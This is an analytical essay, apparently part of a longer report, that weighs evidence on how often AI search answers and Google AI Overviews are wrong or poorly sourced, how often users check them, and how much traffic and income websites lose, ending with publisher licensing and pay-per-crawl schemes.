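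*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes having the model judge its sources before it writes. The model sorts search results into those it may use, those it may use only as a fallback and those it must ignore, relying only on the text of the results and a library of earlier experience. Such a check would have little evidence against a page like Germain's, because the text alone does not reveal that the championship never took place.

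## How often answers are wrong and how often people check them

An AI search system's answer can be right even if it cites a spam page and wrong even if it cites a good one, so the harm to users depends mostly on how often answers are wrong and how often people check them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets 10 wrong answers. If she checks 10 of the 100 answers at random, she will on average catch one error and accept the other nine, even if every check succeeds.

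### False answers and true answers with bad links

An answer can be true even if its link doesn't support it. For example, a chatbot might correctly state that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 but link to a page about the Panama Canal. A link can also support a false answer, as Germain's page about the hot-dog championship fully supported the chatbots' false claim. People who believe an answer are misled only if it is false, though a bad link makes the answer harder to check.

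The start-up Oumi measured both faults in Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder, it examined 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. It ran one round in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and another in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of those correct answers that the links did not support also rose, from 37% to 56%. As shares of all answers, this works out as follows:

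| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links support it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links don't fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Fewer overviews were wrong in February, but the linked pages also confirmed fewer of their answers.

Google says the study has "serious holes", and the 56% is probably too high. The *Times* article counts an answer as ungrounded if the linked sites "did not completely support" it, so a single unsupported detail could be enough. Oumi's checking software is also strict. When Agnoli and colleagues used it in their health audit, its results differed from human coders' judgments on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans thought the source did support the statement. Oumi's headline calls half of AI Overviews "untrustworthy", which readers could easily take to mean that half were false.

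Xu and colleagues found far fewer unsupported claims. They split the overviews for their trending queries into 98,020 single claims and had a language model compare each one with the text of the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) did not appear on the pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The 11.0% may be too high, because the researchers did not collect the social media posts that some overviews cited. If those posts contained every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%.

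In the health audit of September 2026, by contrast, the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements that had a citation (margin of error 45% to 69%), after Agnoli and colleagues corrected for the software's strictness. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, one overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

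Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of claims about health, so the subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap. But their queries were much simpler, and they compared each claim with every page the overview cited. The two teams also used different software to judge support.

Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between how well the links supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One possible reason is that the model answers mostly from its training and adds matching links afterwards. Testing this would require asking Gemini the same questions with and without web search.

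### Errors in health answers

Agnoli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the health answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question in HealthBench, OpenAI's test set for health conversations. An answer earns points for content it should include and loses points for content it should avoid. In a sample of graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

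The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. These are not shares of correct answers. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, and only 11% were for incorrect statements. The criteria were designed for longer chatbot answers, which puts short overviews at a disadvantage.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how graders look for errors. 93.4% of the overviews passed a general check for factual mistakes. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made such a claim. For example, an overview might recommend testing a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, an error that a grader could easily miss without knowing where to look.

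Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the ordinary search results against the same criteria, so their audit shows that the overviews had serious gaps, but not that people would have got better answers from the pages listed below them.

### Chatbots on news and public affairs

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Seven months earlier, Columbia Journalism Review had compared eight AI search engines in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* and judged all of them bad at citing news.

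A newer but smaller test is more favourable to chatbots. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

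Outdated information is a problem in both tests, but comparing them can't show how much accuracy improved because their questions and grading differed. Oumi's two rounds are better evidence of a trend because they used the same benchmark, and wrong answers fell by two-fifths between them, in four months.

New false claims seem to be harder for chatbots, likely because fewer fact-checkers have covered them. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published its own fact checks. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that none had.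 Errors are therefore probably more common on subjects where few people have published a reliable account.

Models also make mistakes when they are given a reliable source. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper that proposes an automated fact-checker, cites a test by the company Vectara that measures how often models add claims a document doesn't support when they summarise it. In the results of 22 October 2026, this hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these are not rates of false statements. But they show that web search alone won't remove errors, and that a newer model isn't always more faithful to its sources.

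### How often people check

Many people now read AI answers without choosing to ask a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults came across AI summaries in search results often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% in 2025.

In Britain, people who choose to search with AI mostly trust it. In the Which? survey of September 2025, 47% of them trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, 35% to some extent, and 15% little or not at all. Trust was higher among frequent users (64%) than occasional ones (31%), but frequent users also checked more, with 36% often or always comparing results with another AI tool, versus 11% of occasional users. About a fifth of all AI search users said they often or always used AI search in place of advice from a healthcare professional.

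Which? asked only about checking with another AI tool, but people check in many ways. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) lists seven, including reading the chatbot's sources, looking for more information online, and asking an expert. It also lists asking the chatbot how confident it is, which is not an independent check.

Click records suggest that people rarely check answers. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions in the household records led to another website, and Pew's 2025 browsing study found that people clicked a link inside a Google AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. But clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because people may click to read more about something they already believe, or ignore the links and check with their own search.

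Yazan and colleagues recorded both kinds of behaviour in the experiment for *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. A button below the chatbot opened Google's results, and a browser extension logged the pages people visited.

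Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from the chatbot's links, so counting clicks on those links would have missed nearly all the checking in this experiment.

Participants were no more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether they visited one depended on the person, particularly on how much they already trusted chatbots. The assumption that people check at random, as in the example of the nine accepted errors, is therefore more realistic than it looks.

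People probably checked answers much more in this study than they do in everyday life. The search button prompted them to check, they earned a small reward for accuracy, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned that they had to install the extension.

Even lawyers, who have a strong professional reason to check AI answers, sometimes don't. *GauntletScore* cites a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one, a US court punished three lawyers because eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool were fictitious. The database doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its output properly.

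### Whether checking catches the errors

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong, even though they could search the web. By a rough calculation from their statistical model, a typical participant chose the right option about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing among the four options.

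Visiting more ordinary websites did not detectably improve accuracy, and the choice of questions may be the main reason. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, so they looked for ones on which web pages disagree. They used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone looking for confirmation could easily find a page with the same mistake. Checking would be far more effective for a question like when the Suez Canal opened.

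People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But the same people were no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so the finding doesn't show that consulting another tool improves accuracy.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. When it was wrong, the odds that they agreed with it were about twice as high as with a neutral version. Participants who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right.

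Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with or without AI help and could also search the web. Those with AI help checked less and got fewer answers right. In another 2024 study, by Si and colleagues, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate overall. But wrong explanations from ChatGPT made them less accurate.

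Searching can mislead people too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) on false and misleading news articles. People who searched online to check such an article were 18–22% more likely to rate it as true.

Chatbot users may also be less able to notice later errors. In the seven learning experiments described earlier, people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, and someone who knows less about a subject has less to check the next answer against.

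### What people would have believed after an ordinary search

A chatbot's errors matter only relative to what the person would otherwise have believed. Without ChatGPT, the man who closed his third page of weedkiller advertisements would probably have believed a fourth page instead of consulting a botanist.

The closest recent comparison is by the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots uncritically spread falsehoods less often than search engines did. The researchers based 30 questions on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

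According to Abu-Fadel, six chatbots failed to challenge the false narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or 6.7%. Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. The standard was lenient towards search, because a page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, and a reader might well have opened a false link on a page that passed. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's were mostly right, but Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

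NPR tested what the systems displayed, not what users came to believe, and propaganda is a different problem from SEO spam. Experiments with real users by Kaiser and colleagues and by Spatharioti and colleagues come closer to measuring belief. In both, people using a language model did at least as well as people using a search engine, except on a task chosen to make the model fail. But neither experiment measured how much spam the search group saw. None of these studies compares what people believe after asking a current chatbot with what they believe after using search results that contain spam.

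Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that 80–90% of health pages that gave a clear yes or no were correct, so a reader who believed the first clear answer would be wrong about 10–20% of the time. In Oumi's test, a similar share of answers (9–15%) were wrong, but the questions were quite different, so the comparison is rough.

### When better answers make up for less checking

If people check at random and every check succeeds, the number of errors they accept is

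number of answers × share that are wrong × (1 − share checked).

Suppose chatbots' error rate halves and people respond by checking answers half as often. The table shows the result for 100 answers, both for someone who starts out checking very little and for someone who starts out checking a lot.

| | Wrong answers | Share checked | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks little, before | 10 | 10% | 9 |
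| Checks little, after | 5 | 5% | 4.75 |
| Checks a lot, before | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Checks a lot, after | 5 | 40% | 3 |

The person who checks little accepts about half as many errors as before, and would accept only 5 even if she stopped checking, while the person who checks a lot accepts more errors than before. A person breaks even when 1 − c = ½ × (1 − c/2), where c is the share of answers checked at the start. This gives c = ⅔, so anyone who starts out checking less than two-thirds of their answers ends up accepting fewer errors.

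Oumi's test gives a similar result. Wrong answers fell from 15 per 100 in October to 9 per 100 in February, so someone who successfully checked fewer than 40% of answers in October would have accepted fewer errors in February without checking any.

This favourable result depends on a better model's errors being as easy to catch as the old model's. Suppose six of the ten wrong answers are so odd that people always notice them, and the other four are so plausible that nobody does. If a better model gets rid of five of the odd ones, the error rate halves, but people still accept the same four wrong answers.

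It can be perfectly reasonable to check less when answers become more reliable. A check is worth making if

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of believing it

is greater than the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, it is worth making when believing an error would cost more than 25 minutes of trouble. If 5% are wrong, the threshold rises to 50 minutes. A wrong release date for a film costs less than that at either rate, and a wrong dose of medicine for a child costs far more.

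People can follow this rule only if they know roughly how often a chatbot is wrong about the kind of question they are asking. The error rate varies from 9% of AI Overviews on short factual questions to 22% on health questions where physicians had a particular mistake in mind. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* mostly checked every answer or none, so they were not adjusting their checking much to the question. Someone who never checks would clearly benefit from a more accurate chatbot, but she would benefit more from checking the few answers that could do real harm.

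## What websites lose when answers replace visits

When someone accepts an AI answer without opening a link, a website loses a visit and often some income. The best evidence on the size of the loss comes from a randomised experiment in early 2026.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 American adults who mainly searched with Google and used Chrome as their only browser. For two weeks, a browser extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, hid AI Overviews from 374 and sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. When it hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

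Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. The table shows how often people in the first two groups clicked through to an outside website, excluding ads.

| Type of search | Clicks per search, overviews shown | Clicks per search, overviews hidden | No click, overviews shown | No click, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Doesn't trigger one | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |
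| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% | 50% |

Where Google showed an overview, it cut clicks by about 38%. On the other searches, the extension had nothing to hide, and as expected, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A June 2026 revision barely changes the result. PPC Land reports that in the revision, overviews appeared on 41% of searches and cut clicks by 39.8%. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, people clicked less once they started seeing overviews and more once they stopped, according to Search Engine Journal.

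The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, clicks on the first organic result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews further down the page made no difference, though Google may place them there for different kinds of queries.

Links inside the overviews replaced little of what sites lost. They supplied only about 7% of the outside clicks on searches with an overview (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Some sites may do much better. One site that opted out of Google's AI features estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). That site may also have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings by opting out.

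People rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it almost exactly the same with and without overviews. Overviews could still have helped, because someone who saves five seconds on a search may not rate Google any higher two weeks later, and the survey didn't test whether people found correct answers. Radsch, who directs a media policy centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, therefore goes too far in concluding in the article's headline that overviews "Give Users Nothing".

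### The effect on all visits from Google

A 38% cut in clicks on 42% of searches would remove about 16% of all clicks (0.38 × 0.42), if those searches would otherwise get as many clicks per search as the rest.

That assumption could be wrong because Google doesn't show overviews at random. Overviews appeared on 60% of searches beginning with a word like "who" or "why", but on only 8% of one- or two-word searches, according to Pew Research Center data reported by Fortune (2025). A person who types "facebook" nearly always clicks a result, while a person who asks when the Suez Canal opened may read the date in a snippet and not click. If searches that trigger overviews would each attract only half as many clicks as other searches even without overviews, they would supply about 27% of all clicks, and the overall loss would be about 10%.

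In this experiment the assumption nearly held. With overviews hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times per search on searches that would have triggered one and 0.66 times on the rest. Across all searches, they clicked 0.52 times per search with overviews shown and 0.64 times with them hidden. That is a loss of 19%, but it includes a chance difference on searches where the extension had no overview to hide.

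Neither method accounts for changes in how much people search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear change. People without overviews made about five fewer searches each than people with them, who averaged 98, but the margin of error was about 17 either way. Overviews could therefore have led people to search somewhat more, offsetting some of the lost clicks. Total clicks per person include any such effect. Among the 713 people who stayed active for the full two weeks, those with overviews made about 51 clicks each, 15% fewer than the roughly 60 made by those without.

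Overviews reduced these users' visits to websites from Google's organic results by roughly 15–19%. The reduction could be different on phones, which the experiment didn't cover, and it will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

### The group sent to AI Mode

People sent to AI Mode clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for those using ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen call this result exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing another that brought back plain web results. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less and may also click less in general, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

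The researchers also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions. Counting each question separately would have given even fewer clicks per search. According to PPC Land, the AI Mode participants who didn't drop out still rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than people using ordinary Google. But the extension forced the first group to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a particular website. People who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may like it much better.

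### What browsing panels and traffic counts add

Pew's researchers had found a similar pattern a year earlier without an experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the query's length and form and each person's habits, but they do not claim that overviews caused the differences.

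Clicks are much rarer in Pew's data than in the experiment, probably in part because of how Pew counted them. Pew downloaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link in the downloaded copy. If Google's results had changed in the meantime, Pew would have missed some clicks. These misses should affect pages with and without overviews alike, so the gap between 8% and 15% is more informative than either percentage.

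The most widely quoted figure is the share of zero-click searches. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) puts it at 68% for US searches from January to April 2026, up from about 60% in 2024. A search counts as zero-click here even if the person then rewords it and clicks a result of the second search. The share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points over the same period.

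SparkToro's figures for the share of Google searches that end without a click come from different companies' panels in different years, so the trend is uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) lists earlier figures of 49% in 2019, nearly 65% in 2020 and 58.5% in 2024. It's hard to believe that people clicked more often in 2024 than in 2020, so a change of panel or method can apparently move the figure by several points.

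Overviews could still explain much of the recent rise. In the revised experiment, they made a search 19 percentage points more likely to end without a click. That would add about 4 points to the overall share if overviews appear on 20% of searches, as SparkToro estimates, or about 8 points if they appear on 41%. AI Mode can't have contributed much, since only 0.34% of searches in SparkToro's data led there. But people often searched without clicking before these features existed, and in the experiment half of searches ended without a click even with overviews hidden.

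Publishers' own traffic has fallen by more than the experiment would predict. Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of publishers, recorded a 34% fall in page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The losses over two years depended heavily on size:

| Publisher's daily page views | Fall in visits from search engines over two years |
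|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 60% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 47% |
| More than 100,000 | 22% |

Total page views at these publishers fell by 6%, which Axios considers a normal change for a year without major elections. Search supplies only part of a publisher's audience. If a site gets a fifth of its page views from Google, a 34% drop in those views reduces its total by about 7%.

These counts can't show how much of the fall is due to AI. Google also changed its rankings several times, and interest in news rises and falls. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the marketing firm Seer Interactive found people clicked 41% less often than a year earlier even on searches without an AI Overview, and nobody has established why. The Review also reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, but more than two of those three years came before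 Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024.

Changes in traffic also vary widely between sites. The publisher of the *Daily Mail* told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the largest fall the publisher claimed, and the publisher has an interest in regulation. Of the five French sites described in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026), one lost nearly half its clicks and another lost about two-thirds, but two held steady.

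### Google's objections

Google dismissed Pew's results, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that the company neither explained the flaws nor published its own figures. Pew's method does have weaknesses, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids the main one by choosing at random who saw overviews.

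In August 2025, Google also said that it was sending websites about as many clicks in total as a year earlier. This could be true even if overviews cut clicks by 15–19%, because the experiment compares searches with and without overviews, not one year with the next. If people made about 18–23% more searches, the total would stay the same. Websites would still get fewer visits than they would without overviews, and some could lose heavily while others gained. Google could settle this by publishing its click totals by type of site.

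Google's other defence is that the lost visits were worth little. According to the blogger McKaye, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has argued three times in public that overviews remove "bounce clicks", in which someone grabs a fact from a page and leaves within seconds. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their revised paper by comparing visits with and without overviews. They found no meaningful difference in how often people left a page within ten seconds without doing anything else, how often they used the back button to return to Google, or how long they stayed.

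The lost visits can't have been nearly all worthless, though they may have been slightly less valuable than the rest. For every 100 visits with overviews, there were about 168 without them. If 20 of the 100 were bounces, and all 68 extra visits were too, the bounce rate would be 20% with overviews and 52% without them, a difference the researchers could hardly have missed. But if only 30% of the extra visits were bounces, the rate without overviews would be 24%, and they might have missed the difference.

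### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to look for the effect on factual questions because it answers so many of them and publishes its traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in both English and French. It compares their monthly visits from search engines before and after May 2024, when Google made AI overviews standard in the United States. Google did not do the same in the European Union until 2025, so the German and French editions show roughly what would have happened without overviews.

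Their model treats the expected number of visits as

usual level for the article in that language × level for the month × e^β,

where the last factor applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. Compared with German, β was −0.0561, and e^−0.0561 is 0.9455, so visits to the English articles fell by 5.45%. Compared with French, they fell by 4.82%. The average of the two comes to about 100 million lost visits a month.

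This is much smaller than the loss in the experiment, partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended overviews to other countries later in 2024. Overviews also appeared on fewer searches at the time.

The 5% estimate is less certain than the number of articles suggests. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, so the result depends on the comparison language. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans and French people in 2024, some of the loss would be due to chatbots. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measures referrals.

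Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the lost visits would be worth about $0.9–$3.1 million a month to a site that does. This is based on 100 million visits and display advertising revenue of roughly $9–$31 per thousand page views. The two cents per visit in the weedkiller example, or $20 per thousand, falls within that range.

Evidence that chatbots have drawn readers away from Wikipedia is weaker. A study reported by King's College London found no fall in Wikipedia use after ChatGPT's release, only slower growth in languages where ChatGPT was available. But DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) reports that monthly visits fell 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025, based on Similarweb's estimates. That period began eight months before ChatGPT came out, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia,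 reported in 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year and blamed both AI and social media.

### Stack Overflow and other early losses to chatbots

The programming forum Stack Overflow lost activity before Google launched AI Overviews. Two 2024 studies cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, one by Burtch and colleagues and one by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that people took part less and asked fewer questions after ChatGPT's release. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the homework-help company Chegg was also hurt early, and its share price collapsed in May 2023. Programmers and students took up chatbots early, and a chatbot could do most of what these two sites offered.

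When people take their questions to chatbots, forums lose public answers as well as advertising income. If a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the next person with the same problem can't find the answer online. Wikipedia recruits its writers from its readers, so losing readers may also mean losing writers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025) of recent, popular Wikipedia articles, which found that those most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers after its release. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

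### Google's summaries compared with chatbots

Websites lose visits when people who use Google read its AI Overviews instead of clicking through, and when people ask chatbots instead of using Google. Overviews probably cause more of the loss across websites as a whole.

If the 14% of Google's users who visit ChatGPT all cut their searches as much as the regular users in the household records did, websites would lose about 5.5% of their search visits. The 14% might be too low, because it may miss people who use ChatGPT only through its phone app. If it were 24%, the share of American adults who told Pew they use a chatbot daily, the loss would be about 9%. In the experiment, Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 15–19%, roughly two to three times as much. Most of the loss therefore doesn't depend on people searching less.

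This comparison is rough because the household estimate has a wide margin of error and both estimates come from desktop users. The two kinds of loss also overlap. When a question moves from Google to ChatGPT, websites lose about 0.6 clicks if Google would have shown only links, but less than 0.4 if it would have shown an overview. Chatbots send few visits back, supplying less than 1% of publishers' referrals even after visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, according to Axios.

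### Whether spam sites or useful sites lose the visits

Lost visits do a lot of harm to the quality of information if they would have gone to useful pages, but little if they would have gone to spam. No study has sorted the lost visits this way. Agarwal and Sen recorded the pages that people opened, so researchers could use their data to do it.

Indirect evidence suggests that useful sites lose a good deal of traffic. When overviews were hidden, people stayed just as long on the pages they visited, so the extra visits didn't go mainly to pages they immediately left. The losses were greatest for the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues found that many of the top results for health questions come from government agencies and hospitals. In DataReportal's figures, 36 of 50 information sites lost traffic over three years, and some of the most reputable appeared to lose the most.

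The affiliate spam that Bevendorff and colleagues counted may have lost less traffic to overviews than an encyclopedia has, because it is aimed at buyers. PPC Land reports that overviews cut clicks on informational searches by 0.26 per search, but had no clear effect on searches by people who wanted to buy something or reach a particular site. Those estimates are noisy, because only 12% of searches had to do with buying. A search like "best headphones" could also count as either informational or commercial.

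Small sites lost the most in Chartbeat's data. Households that adopted chatbots in 2023 also made 41.8% fewer requests to the web's smallest sites, while their traffic to the 500 largest held steady, according to UCLA Anderson Review's report on the study by Padilla and colleagues. But size is a poor measure of quality, since both the groundskeeper and the operator run small sites.

Even if the groundskeeper and the spam operator lose the same share of visits, the groundskeeper is more likely to stop updating his page. In the earlier example, the operator spent $10,000 on ten thousand pages and earned $48,000 in a year. A 40% cut leaves $28,800, still almost three times the cost. Suppose the groundskeeper puts $400 worth of work a year into keeping his page accurate and earns $500 from it. The same cut leaves him with $300, so he will stop unless he enjoys the work enough to do it at a loss.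 The operator might make fewer new pages too, but the existing ones cost almost nothing to leave online. The share of spam could therefore rise even if spam sites lose the same share of visits as other sites.

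## How publishers are paid and what economic models predict

Websites that lose visits to AI answers may be able to replace the lost income. An AI company can license a publisher's articles, pay each time its crawler fetches a page, or pay when an answer uses an article. A court can also make the company pay for copying without permission. These methods reward different publishers, and some would pay low-quality sites as readily as reliable ones.

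### A fee that would replace the lost visits

In the household records, 31.1 of every 100 Google queries and 5.4 of every 100 ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website. If someone uses ChatGPT instead of Google 100 times, websites therefore lose 25.7 visits, worth 51 cents if advertising brings in $20 per thousand visits. By this rough estimate, an AI company would have to pay websites about half a cent each time to make up for the loss.

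This is only an illustration, because sessions and queries are different units. If each session replaced three queries, websites would lose about 88 visits per 100 sessions, and the fee would have to be 1.8 cents. But a session spent drafting a letter may not replace any searches, in which case websites would lose no visits.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a cleaner calculation because it counts searches on both sides. Each search with an AI Overview led to 0.23 fewer clicks to websites, a loss of 0.46 cents at the same rate. At the advertising rates used in the Wikipedia study, $9–$31 per thousand page views, the loss would be between 0.2 and 0.7 cents.

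At half a cent per search, the fee would come to about $5 billion a year. This assumes ChatGPT runs about 2.7 billion searches a day, based on OpenAI's figure of one-fifth of Google's volume. The loss to websites is probably smaller, since ChatGPT runs some of those searches for requests that nobody would have typed into Google.

### Licence deals

In a licence deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles for an agreed period. The deal may cover training, answering users' questions, or both. The best-known amounts come from press reports:

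| Seller and buyer | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

The first three figures come from a list of more than 40 deals that Everything-PR (2026) updated in late November, with a warning that both parties have confirmed few of them. The fourth comes from CJR. Amazon may use the *Times*' articles to train its models, but Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) notes that the agreement excludes Wirecutter, the newspaper's product recommendation site.

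These sums can replace the income from a lot of traffic for the publishers that receive them. At two cents a visit, $50 million equals the income from 2.5 billion visits. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 large newspaper sites, which averaged about 2.1 billion visits a year each.

Most websites get no such offer. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that training licences go largely to famous news sources or to companies like Getty Images that can supply a lot of material at once. An expert interviewed by the Reuters Institute said OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signed a handful more. Negotiating with the groundskeeper would cost an AI company more than his one page is worth.

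A licence is unlikely to finance much spam, because the buyer chooses the publisher and can look at its work first. But a fixed payment doesn't grow when a newspaper checks its facts more carefully, or shrink when it adds a careless "best headphones" section. The publisher needs other reasons to maintain quality, such as keeping its subscribers or getting the contract renewed.

Some deals pay publishers according to use. The media company People Inc. sells content to Microsoft through a marketplace. According to Digiday, People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, calls this arrangement "a la carte" and the company's lump-sum deal with OpenAI "all you can eat", and he is happy with both.

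### Charging crawlers for each page

Small sites could in principle sell access to AI companies automatically, without negotiating. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, began testing a system for this. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes how the site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it. A crawler accepts the price in the header, a short technical note sent with every page request. Cloudflare then charges the AI company and pays the site, as Dataconomy explains, so both need a Cloudflare account.

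Paying per fetch rewards a site more for having many pages than for having useful ones. Suppose ten AI crawlers each fetch every page once a week and pay half a cent per fetch. Each page would then earn $2.60 a year. The operator would collect $26,000 from ten thousand pages that cost $10,000 to make, while the groundskeeper would get $2.60 for a page that takes him $400 worth of work. AI companies would have good reason to stop paying for the operator's pages, but they have to decide whether to pay for a page before their crawlers can read it.

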